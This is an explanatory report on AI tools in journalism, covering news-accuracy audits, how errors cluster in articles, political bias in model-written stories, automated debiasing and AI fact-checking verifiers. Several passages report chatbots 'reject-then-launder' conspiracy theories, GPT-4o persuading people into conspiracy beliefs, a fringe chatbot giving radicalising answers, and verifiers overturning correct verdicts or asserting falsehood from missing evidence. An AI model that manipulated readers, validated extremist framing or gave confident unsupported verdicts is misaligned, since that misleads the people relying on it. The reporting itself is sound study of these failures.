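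The study is small and describes its findings as directional. It covers one topic, and nobody checked the single annotator's judgements, even though interpretive errors are partly a matter of opinion. Some editors, for example, would not object to a tool saying that a newspaper article was "written for a general audience". The questions may also have encouraged such remarks, since one asked for a comparison between a court ruling and a *Washington Post* article about the case.

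The gap between the tools could be due to chance. The difference between 13% and 40% of 15 responses is four responses, and two equally reliable tools would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate. That is plausible, since a tool that must attach a passage to each claim has less room for commentary. But the tools differ in other ways, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of citations from the effects of those differences.

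### Twenty-two broadcasters and four assistants

The EBU and BBC study is much larger, but it tested a different task. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to provoke errors. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted the block for the test. The journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

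They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. For each criterion, the table shows the share of answers with a significant issue, and the lowest and highest shares among the participating broadcasters.

| Criterion | All answers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
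| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Accuracy of quotations (answers with quotations only) | 12% | 2% | 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinion or value judgement added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% | 2% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, the most common kind, such as giving no link or citing a page that did not contain the claim, so it is not a rate of false answers. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to what most people would call getting the news wrong, but it also includes outdated answers, such as those naming Francis as pope weeks after his death.

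Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, which average about 34%. Gemini's main problem was sourcing, which affected 72% of its answers. It often wrote "according to" the broadcaster but linked to another organisation or gave no link. The study suggests that the instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this, so Gemini might have done better without it. A newsroom tool may well contain the same instruction. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18–22%.

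Some of the inaccurate answers misread a good source. ChatGPT said Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed a man's conviction, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer thought it was unfair to the police and likely to lead to a complaint. Missing context could be just as misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and found an effect in 25 of those.

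Results varied greatly by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants had the most difficulty when the story had moved quickly or the answer depended on who was making a claim, as is often the case in news.

The raters were not neutral, because they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using. Some of those organisations are also in dispute with AI companies, including CBC/Radio-Canada, which is suing OpenAI. The gap between 26% at one broadcaster and 67% at another may partly reflect how strict the raters were, and partly real differences between languages. Even so, the published examples are specific enough that most editors would agree with the complaints.

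These figures are also a year and a half old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers containing a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the products, so some of the change may not be real. Nobody seems to have repeated the international study in 2026. In July the EBU was still campaigning over AI-generated news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported the 2025 figures alongside the EBU's demands.

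Another study suggests that chatbots were still making many errors in the spring of 2026. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also found that 90% of the election answers failed, but it counted any inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources as a failure.

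Hagar and colleagues' TikTok study found few wrong facts and a lot of overconfident interpretation, whereas the broadcasters flagged accuracy problems more than three times as often as opinions presented as facts. The most likely explanation is that Hagar's tools had the relevant documents, while the broadcasters' assistants had to find them. When a tool has good documents, more of the remaining errors concern interpretation and attribution. An editor checking text that a tool wrote from supplied documents should therefore spend less time on the spelling of names and more on who said what.

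### Chatbots against propaganda

Chatbots look much better when compared with the search engines reporters would otherwise use. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. They turned each story into two questions, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

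*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) is an AI-drafted article with a human editor. In the test it describes, chatbots debunked the propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and search engines. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

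The 7% excludes muddled answers, which mixed correction with falsehood. If those also count as failures, as they probably should for a newsroom, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the time. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report a similar 24% for ten Western chatbots that NewsGuard tested on pro-China claims. The standard for search engines was also easy, because a results page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it would to most American reporters.

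One of the muddled answers shows how a newsroom that shortens such text can lose an important warning. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph, so a tool or an editor cutting the answer to its first three paragraphs would have removed the warning and kept the magazine's name.

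Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions also makes the chatbots' good results less convincing, because NewsGuard had already published fact checks of every story, which a chatbot could find and repeat. Abu-Fadel cites separate research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. Suzgun's team altered small details in questions about the day's news and found chatbots far more gullible. Reporters often work on stories that no fact-checker has reached yet, so their experience may be closer to Suzgun's results than to NPR's.

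NPR also checked only the central claim of each answer, so a chatbot could reject the propaganda and still invent a date or omit an attribution. The test is good evidence that a reporter can start researching a dubious claim with a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether a newsroom can publish what a chatbot writes.

### From errors per claim to errors per article

An editor deciding whether to publish unread text needs to know how many articles will contain an error. If an article makes n checkable claims, and each has the same independent probability p of being wrong, then:

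P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the pool story contains 30 checkable claims, counting names, figures, dates and who said what. With an error rate of 1% per claim, the probability that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or 0.74, so about 26% of such articles contain at least one error. At 0.1% per claim, the share falls to about 3%. A verifier model, which checks the first model's output, would have to remove nine in ten errors to reduce the rate per claim from 1% to 0.1%.

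In practice errors are not independent. In the TikTok study, a faulty response contained on average 4 hallucinations from Gemini, 3 from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT. Gemini hallucinated in 40% of its responses, so it averaged 1.6 hallucinations per response overall. If these had been spread randomly, about 80% of its responses would have contained at least one, twice the actual share. ChatGPT's errors were hardly clustered, but all these averages are rough because the study had so few responses.

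Clustering happens because one mistake leads to others. If the tool misreads the minutes and decides that the council saved the pool, it will get the headline wrong, then the reaction, then the effect on the budget. The share of faulty articles is then the average number of errors per article divided by the average number in a faulty one:

share of articles with an error = n × p ÷ (average errors in a faulty article)

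If an article makes 30 claims and 1% of claims are wrong, it contains 0.3 errors on average. About 26% of such articles would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently, but only 10% would if each faulty article contained three.

| Error rate per claim | Articles with an error, if errors are independent | Articles with an error, if faulty articles average three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
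| 1% | 26% | 10% |
| 4.1% | 72% | 41% |

The number of errors published is the same either way, but clustering changes how editors should look for them. An editor who finds one mistake in a draft should expect more, and may do better to discard the draft than to correct it. Spot checks also become less reliable. Suppose an editor reads ten articles and would notice any error. If errors are independent at 1% per claim, the chance that all ten articles are clean is about 5%. If each faulty article instead contains three errors, the chance is about 35%, so a bad tool could easily pass.

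Errors can also cluster across articles. If the tool's archive search keeps wrongly returning Ruth Marlow as council leader, every council story that week will repeat the mistake. The newsroom could go a month without publishing an error and then publish thirty articles with the same one.

The last row of the table uses a measured rate. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve from those pages, so 11% were unsupported. Some of the 7.0% may be true and come from a page the summary did not cite. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages. Xu and colleagues also found that better sources did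 not make the claims much more faithful, so restricting a tool to reputable outlets would not solve the problem.

Google's summaries answer search queries, so 4.1% is a better guide to background paragraphs written from a web search than to a rewrite of a reporter's copy. The rate should be lower for rewrites, but good public figures for the newest models are hard to find. Vectara, an AI company, regularly uses detection software to score how faithfully models summarise articles from a private collection, and has made the test harder as models have improved. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes a better automatic judge for Vectara's test and acknowledges that existing detectors have limits. They may miss attribution drift, because the claim does appear in the article.

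A newsroom can measure its own error rate by checking a sample of drafts claim by claim, but the sample has to be large. If an editor checks 1,000 claims, or about 33 articles, and finds ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the range is wider when errors cluster in the same articles. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same check would typically find one error or none, which is too few to tell a very good tool from a fairly good one.

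## Bias in selection, framing and wording

An article can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead its readers. Take a city council that votes 8 to 5 to limit rent rises to 3% a year. Rents there have gone up 24% in three years. The limit exempts new buildings for 15 years. A developers' association says its members will review their plans for 400 flats, and the city's housing economist expects the policy to help existing tenants stay put but to reduce the number of homes for rent. A writing tool could open the story in either of these ways:

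- "Tenants who have seen rents rise 24% in three years won relief on Tuesday, when the council limited annual increases to 3%."
- "Developers will review plans for 400 flats after the council imposed limits on rent increases on Tuesday."

Both openings are accurate. If the first story never mentions the economist, readers won't learn that the policy may make it harder to find a home. If the second leaves out the exemption, they will probably assume that the limit applies to the 400 flats.

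### What a fact-check can detect

| Where bias enters | Example from the rent story | Can a sentence-by-sentence check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of story | The paper covers the vote but ignores eviction figures that came out the same day | No, because the missing story has no sentences |
| Choice of sources | The story quotes three landlords and one tenant | No, if all four quotations are accurate |
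| Order and framing | The 400 flats come first and the exemption comes last, or never | Rarely, because each fact is correct |
| Single words | "Imposed" or "approved", "relief" or "price controls" | Sometimes: "cut rents" is false, but "imposed" is a matter of judgement |

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research that distinguishes between lexical bias, in the wording, and informational bias, in the selection and emphasis of facts. A check that starts from a draft's sentences can find some lexical bias but almost no informational bias. To find the missing exemption, a checker would have to start from the council's documents, list what the draft left out and decide which of those facts readers need.

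### Where the bias comes from

Some bias comes from the training text. If most articles about rent control also mention housing shortages, a model will tend to mention them too, whether or not the policy being reported is likely to cause one. Developers then tune the model by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If those people preferred answers that sympathised with tenants or avoided taking sides, the model may do the same in a news story.

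The wording of a prompt can add bias the journalist never intended. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots, describes a test with two prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed each claim without endorsing it. A reporter who asks for a paragraph on "the council's attack on landlords" may therefore get one that presents the council's actions as an attack.

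Retrieval adds bias through the pages the search selects, including the preference for English-language pages that made the chatbots perform worse in Hindi. When Forum AI asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer. Better answers cited polling by Pew and Gallup. About 15% of the 12,542 answers in the audit cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, as did 35% of those on foreign policy. A story could pass a fact-check despite this bias if it quoted and named such sources correctly.

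### An early test on news articles

Until 2024, most research on political bias in LLMs used questionnaires, which don't show how a model writes a news story. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, compared machine-written articles with human ones on the same events. They selected 2,100 human-written articles, 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and, as a control, sport. They gave nine models a summary of each article, written by a journalist or editor, and asked each model for three 250-word versions, one with no instruction about politics, one left-wing and one right-wing. This produced 56,700 synthetic articles.

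Two classifiers estimated the probability that each text was left-wing or right-wing. One tended to err towards the left and the other towards the right, so the researchers averaged them. They then calculated:

slant = P(right-wing) − P(left-wing)

shift = slant of the machine-written article − slant of the human original

If the original has a slant of −0.1 and the synthetic version −0.4, the shift is −0.3, a move to the left. Subtracting the original's slant removes the effect of any bias in the classifiers, provided that the bias is the same for human and machine writing.

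Four of the nine models were base models, trained only to predict text, and five were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests. The base models leaned slightly left, and asking for a political slant had little effect on them. The instruction-tuned models leaned further left even when the prompt didn't mention politics, and GPT-4 leaned furthest. Asking for a right-wing article moved most of these models only as far as the centre. Trhlik and Stenetorp found the same overall pattern when they used five LLMs as judges instead of the classifiers.

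Three of the base models had an instruction-tuned version in the study, so tuning is a likely cause of the difference. The base models also received differently worded prompts, which could be another cause. Tuning doesn't always add a slant, since one tuned model, Gemma Instruct, wrote mostly neutral articles whatever it was asked to write. All nine models are now obsolete.

### What later studies found

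Newer models lean towards the centre in some tests. Kennedy and colleagues asked nine of them to summarise 1,000 news articles in four ways, faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the political slant of the summaries. GPT-5 produced a recognisably left-wing summary 89% of the time when told to write from the left, but a right-wing one only about 60% of the time when told to write from the right. Most failures were labelled centrist. Grok 4 was the exception, succeeding 95% of the time from the left and 83% from the right. The researchers suggest that cautious safety training pulls the other models towards the centre, though they didn't test this.

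The faithful summaries, which matter most to a newsroom, kept the original article's political label 38–44% of the time. This is weak evidence that they lost the article's viewpoint, because Gemini did about as badly at labelling the original articles, so even an exact copy would probably have scored little better. The best model at labelling the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct for 48% of articles, compared with 33% for guessing.

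The best evidence in favour of AI summaries comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*. They had the AI tools in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarise 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A model that the researchers had validated against human judgements rated the slant of the articles and summaries. The summaries toned down 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and added a slant to fewer than 6% of neutral ones. They also reduced the anger in 56% of angry articles.

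Summaries toned down articles unevenly, moderating 41% of those favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues think this may be because the sources expressed the two kinds of partisanship differently. In Edge, summaries softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Yet the share of sentences that the source supported was almost the same for left-wing and right-wing outlets, at 88.5% and 88.0%. A fact-check of Edge's summaries would therefore not have revealed that Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often.

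A more neutral summary isn't always fairer. If an investigation shows that a landlord broke the law, a summary can become more neutral by leaving out the evidence.

Forum AI got a less favourable result when it tested chatbots that answer questions, with nearly a quarter of the answers failing its neutrality test. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed. The overall failure rate is also uncertain, because the AI judges that scored the answers agreed with Forum AI's experts 86% of the time. ChatGPT was by far the most accurate of the four, with factual errors in about 9% of its answers, but it still failed both voter ID prompts.

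The two studies are compatible because a summariser works from an article whose sources and angle someone has already chosen, while a chatbot answering a question has to choose them itself. On this evidence, editors should worry more about political bias in explainers and background paragraphs than in summaries of finished stories.

### Removing bias automatically

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a system meant to add missing viewpoints and remove biased wording. It starts from an online discussion, by default on Reddit. GPT-4o picks out five topics and writes several reasons to agree and disagree on each. The system summarises both sides, merges the summaries and expands the result into a news article. A detector then estimates the probability that each sentence is biased, and a small model trained to make text more neutral rewrites the flagged sentences. If that rewrite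 doesn't go far enough, a larger model rewrites them again. The user can compare the versions and choose which to keep.

The evaluation measured bias reduction as the relative fall in the detector's probability that a sentence is biased, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.07 is a reduction of about 91%. The two small rewriting models achieved 82% and 85%, and the combination with a larger model achieved 92%. The detector that flags sentences in the system also scored the rewrites, so these figures show that the rewriters can lower the detector's score, but not that a reader would find the article fairer. The evaluation included no readers or journalists.

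GPT-4o also produced more varied opinions than the models in an earlier study, but the measure covered only how much the opinions differed from one another, not whether anyone in the discussion held them. For the rent story, the system might change "imposed" to "approved", but it corrects one sentence at a time, so it would not restore the exemption for new buildings, which no sentence mentions. Reddit users may not mention the exemption either. A merged summary that gives both sides equal space could also make a fringe opinion look as common as a popular one.

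Changing single words may have little effect on readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested two kinds of rewriting on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US broadcaster. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". Each of 176 Republicans read ten headlines, a random mix of original and softened versions. The softened versions did not increase their trust, their sense that the headline told the whole story, or their willingness to consider its view. A separate group of conservatives did rate the softened versions as slightly less biased, at 59 out of 100 against 63.

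In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences in a more conservative style. It rewrote the same headline to describe Trump's "recent stance" as "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the line below to say that the White House intended to simplify hiring rules. Such rewrites improved conservatives' responses on all three measures, and liberals did not react against them.

The reframed headline also turns the columnist's accusation that the administration was licensing discrimination into a report that unnamed people hold that view. This is roughly the reverse of attribution drift, and it can mislead by making a well-supported finding look like an opinion. Higher trust in a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate.

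Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models play the participants, each with a real person's age, gender, race and political attitudes. All six predicted that the word changes would work, though they had no effect on people. For the reframed headlines, the models usually got the direction right but exaggerated some of the effects, and three predicted a liberal backlash that did not occur. All six also predicted that the reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side, but it did not. A newsroom that asked one of these models whether its edits had made a story more trustworthy would have got a falsely encouraging answer. The experiment did not test editors, who might have guessed wrong too.

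### Correct facts, poor judgement

In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes three studies as showing that chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement. This description fits the first study well, the second partly and the third hardly at all.

*Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of nine chatbots on the far-right attacks of 22 July 2011 in Norway, in which one man killed 77 people. Two Norwegian firms, Factiverse and Revontulet, gave the chatbots 208 prompts, half in Norwegian and half in English. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to ones with conspiracy theories hidden in their premises. The chatbots passed between 64% and 96% of the tests, and Anthropic's models did best.

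The chatbots mostly stated the basic facts correctly, but several rejected a conspiracy theory and then credited the "legitimate concerns" behind it in the same answer. The researchers call this pattern "reject-then-launder". Grok, for example, wrote that nationalist perspectives "correctly identify selective application of collective blame". A newsroom tool could do the same in an anniversary article by condemning the attack and then adding a paragraph on public unease about immigration. A fact-checker could confirm that the unease exists, so an editor would have to ask why the paragraph belongs in the article.

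Two AI models, xAI's Grok and one from OpenAI, graded the answers. Their results differed by up to 17 percentage points, more than half the gap between the best and worst chatbots. The middle of the ranking is therefore not very reliable. Chatbots from both companies were among the worst performers, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the result.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, tested ten chatbots and AI companions in longer conversations. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) analyses about 1,800 responses to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Many responses mixed correction with validation. The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 as conversations went on, but more than half of these systems gave responses that actively challenged or redirected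 the user, and only one in 30 mainstream responses was high-risk. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design probably matters more than the user's prompts. That makes the choice of model important for a newsroom, although few reporters would write a story through a long conversation of this kind.

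Unlike the first two audits, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) measures factual errors, which a fact-check can catch. It tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

Fact-checking also removes a large part of a model's power to mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o talked people into conspiracy beliefs, but telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect, so much of its persuasive power must have come from false claims. The misleading content that remains after fact-checking is harder to find.

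### Biased editors and shared models

Human newsrooms are biased too, and an editor may not notice a slant that matches her own. In the browser study, 39% of the original articles had a detectable political slant, though the researchers had deliberately included partisan outlets. Bias is easier to test for in a model than in an editor, who would notice the experiment. Researchers can have a model report the same rent vote a thousand times, change only which party proposed the limit, and compare the stories. If the stories differ, the newsroom can change the prompt or the model and run the test again.

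This is a strong argument for testing models before using them, but it depends on having a good measure of bias. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on the same articles and found that they assess political slant differently. Most automatic measures also score only the text they are given, so a story that omits the exemption can score as perfectly neutral. Researchers can also measure the output of human newsrooms at scale. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which uses an LLM to analyse how outlets cover particular people and organisations, cites earlier work that ranked 50,000 news sources.

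Even if a model were no more biased than the average editor, it would matter how many newspapers used it. Suppose ten papers cover the rent vote and each has a 20% chance of leaving out the exemption. On average, two of them will leave it out. If ten editors decide independently, the chance that all ten omit it is:

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of omitting a particular fact from a story. If they all publish the same model's story, written from the same prompt and sources, there is a 20% chance that all ten omit it. The average number of omissions is the same as if each paper had written its own story independently, but a reader who buys a second paper is now unlikely to find the missing fact there.

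Real newsrooms fall between these extremes. Editors read one another's newspapers and often print the same agency copy, so their choices were never independent. Newspapers that share a model may still give it different instructions and documents. Buying models from different suppliers may help less than it seems, because most of the commercial models that Kennedy and colleagues tested largely agreed on which articles were left-wing or right-wing. The test covered only labelling, so the models' writing might differ more.

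A shared model also makes errors easier to correct, since one change can improve ten newspapers at once. But someone has to notice an omission first, and editors often do so because a rival paper has printed the missing fact.

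## Using AI to check AI

The strongest argument for removing the editor is that software can do the checking too. A second model can compare thirty claims in a story with the council's minutes, which an editor with thirty seconds per story can't do. It can do this at any hour and for very little money, and it checks the two-hundredth article of the day as thoroughly as the first. Even an imperfect model would make the newspaper more accurate if it missed fewer errors than the editor it replaced.

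### How a verifier works

A verifier model checks a draft in four steps. Suppose the newsroom's tool has written this sentence about the swimming pool: "The building is beyond repair, and closing it will save £310,000 a year."

The verifier first splits the text into separate claims, here one about the building and one about the saving. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "closing it" becomes "closing the swimming pool". *CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates this step with a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check until the software replaces "He" with Einstein's name. Careless splitting can also remove an attribution. If the draft had correctly reported that Cllr Reid said the building was beyond repair, a verifier that cut off "Cllr Reid said" would check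 whether the building was beyond repair, which the draft never claimed.

Next, the verifier searches the sources for a passage relevant to each claim. It then judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The minutes support only the claim that Cllr Reid called the building beyond repair. A verifier that only matches words would miss this attribution drift.

Finally, the system passes the claim, repairs it or rejects the draft. Here, it would repair the claim by putting back "Cllr Reid said" and "the finance officer estimated". A repaired sentence needs checking again, because the model that rewrites it can introduce a new error.

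Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through a system of this kind, built on a small open model. They first made the search easy by supplying collections that held little except the right evidence, and it found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 clearly true or false claims as lacking evidence, although it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the judging model gave no verdict, and in the other 18 the system's safety rules overturned the verdict it gave.

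One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the sentence that refutes this and produced a correct explanation of why the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. In a newsroom, many failures of this kind would be false alarms, since a cautious system holds back whatever it can't confirm. False alarms waste an editor's time but don't put errors into print.

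The researchers then checked the same claims against full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan further searches did not restore it. A larger model would probably do better overall, but when ten models from eight families judged identical evidence, they too sometimes declined to decide or had their verdicts overturned.

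### Good evidence and no evidence

An AI fact-checker can do worse with poor evidence than with none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 real-world claims three times with the same prompt. The model judged 87.3% correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with evidence from a simple keyword search. Newsrooms would use a better search, and on 55 claims about climate the keyword search lowered accuracy by only nine points. The model had probably learned about many of the 63 claims in training, so without evidence it would likely score below 81.0% on news too recent to be in its training data, such as last night's council vote.

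The best-known result in favour of automated checking comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate about 6,100 political claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each rating with a measure called F1:

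F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the rating "False", precision is the share of claims the model rated "False" that PolitiFact also rated "False". Recall is the share of claims PolitiFact rated "False" that the model also rated "False". The overall score is the average F1 across the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

Without outside sources, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.27. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the six closest to each claim. Its score rose to 0.90, and most of the other models improved by similar amounts. The search results included the right article for 96–98% of claims.

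However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was what the model had to predict. The 0.90 is therefore mostly evidence that a model can look up an answer that professional fact-checkers have already worked out. This is still useful, because a verifier with a database of past fact-checks will probably catch a draft that repeats a false statistic a politician often uses.

Breaking news has no such database, because fact-checkers need time to investigate a claim and will never investigate most council votes. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that models may perform worse on it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center points out that keeping a database current is also hard, since someone has to update it continuously and deal with conflicting evidence. When the search failed to find the right article, the models often gave a rating anyway, although they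 could have answered "not enough information".

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two models, GPT-4o and GLM, write 92 news stories with false details, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and had the same models check them. When GPT-4o checked claims from its own stories, it failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 39% of the national news claims and 80% of the local news claims.

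Web search helped, but it also made the model bolder. For GPT-4o's stories, the results changed as follows:

| Verdict on the claim | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 69% |
| Correct, but for a wrong reason | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wrong | 4.7% | 13% |
| None given | 45% | 16% |

The share of true claims that the model called false rose from 2.4% to 15%. When the search returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict about two-thirds of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that it took the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false.

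Both models are more than two years old, and current ones search much better. But no model can find a page about an event that nobody has reported yet, so a verifier that treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood will reject a newspaper's exclusives. To check original reporting, the verifier has to work from the reporter's own material, such as notes, recordings and documents.

### One in six at VG

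Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses a second model for a task where the evidence is always available. One model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and the second checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. Trattner discloses that he directs a media research centre partly funded by VG's owner, Schibsted.

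One in six is a rejection rate. To decide whether a person can stop checking, a newsroom needs the catch rate, the share of the errors present that the check finds. The two are related as follows:

rejection rate = (share faulty × catch rate) + (share sound × false alarm rate)

The same rejection rate can come from a good verifier or a poor one. Both of the invented systems below reject one attempt in six:

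| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are faulty | 10% | 40% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Sound attempts wrongly rejected | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Rejection rate | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Faulty share of what passes | 2.4% | 29% |

An editor could reasonably skim what System A passes, but would have to read everything System B passes. The rejection rate also depends on the model that writes the suggestions. If VG installed a better one, rejections would fall even though the verifier was no worse. A newsroom can measure the catch rate by having people check a random sample of the suggestions that passed, or by planting known errors and counting how many the verifier finds.

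At VG, a journalist checks the suggestions the second model lets through, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. *How VG Built an AI "Buddy" for Journalists* (VG, 2026) describes a similar rule for Buddy Reader, a tool that suggests improvements to drafts. A person reviews every suggestion before using it. The second model saves journalists from reading some bad suggestions, but it doesn't replace their check.

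### Dividing the work among components

Some researchers have tried to automate more of the newsroom by giving each job to a separate component. *AI-Press* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. Its "Searchers" gather material from a news archive, a fact database and the web, and its "Writers" turn it into a draft. A "Reviewer" then criticises the draft and a "Rewriter" revises it, for as many rounds as the journalist chooses. The system can also generate comments from simulated readers, which the journalist can use to change the story before publishing it.

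The Reviewer has to judge whether the facts in a draft are "accurate and reliable", but its instructions include only the draft, not the documents the Writers used. If the Writer had invented a £310,000 saving, the Reviewer could judge only whether the figure seemed plausible.

Liu and colleagues designed AI-Press to keep a person in the loop but excluded people from the test so they wouldn't influence the results. They gave five models the abstracts of 300 published articles, had each write full articles with and without AI-Press, and asked GPT-4o to score the results from 0 to 5. AI-Press usually raised the scores. When GPT-4o wrote the news stories, for example, their comprehensiveness score rose from 3.50 to 3.83. In a separate test on three articles, scores stopped improving after about two rounds of revision, and one article got worse in the third.

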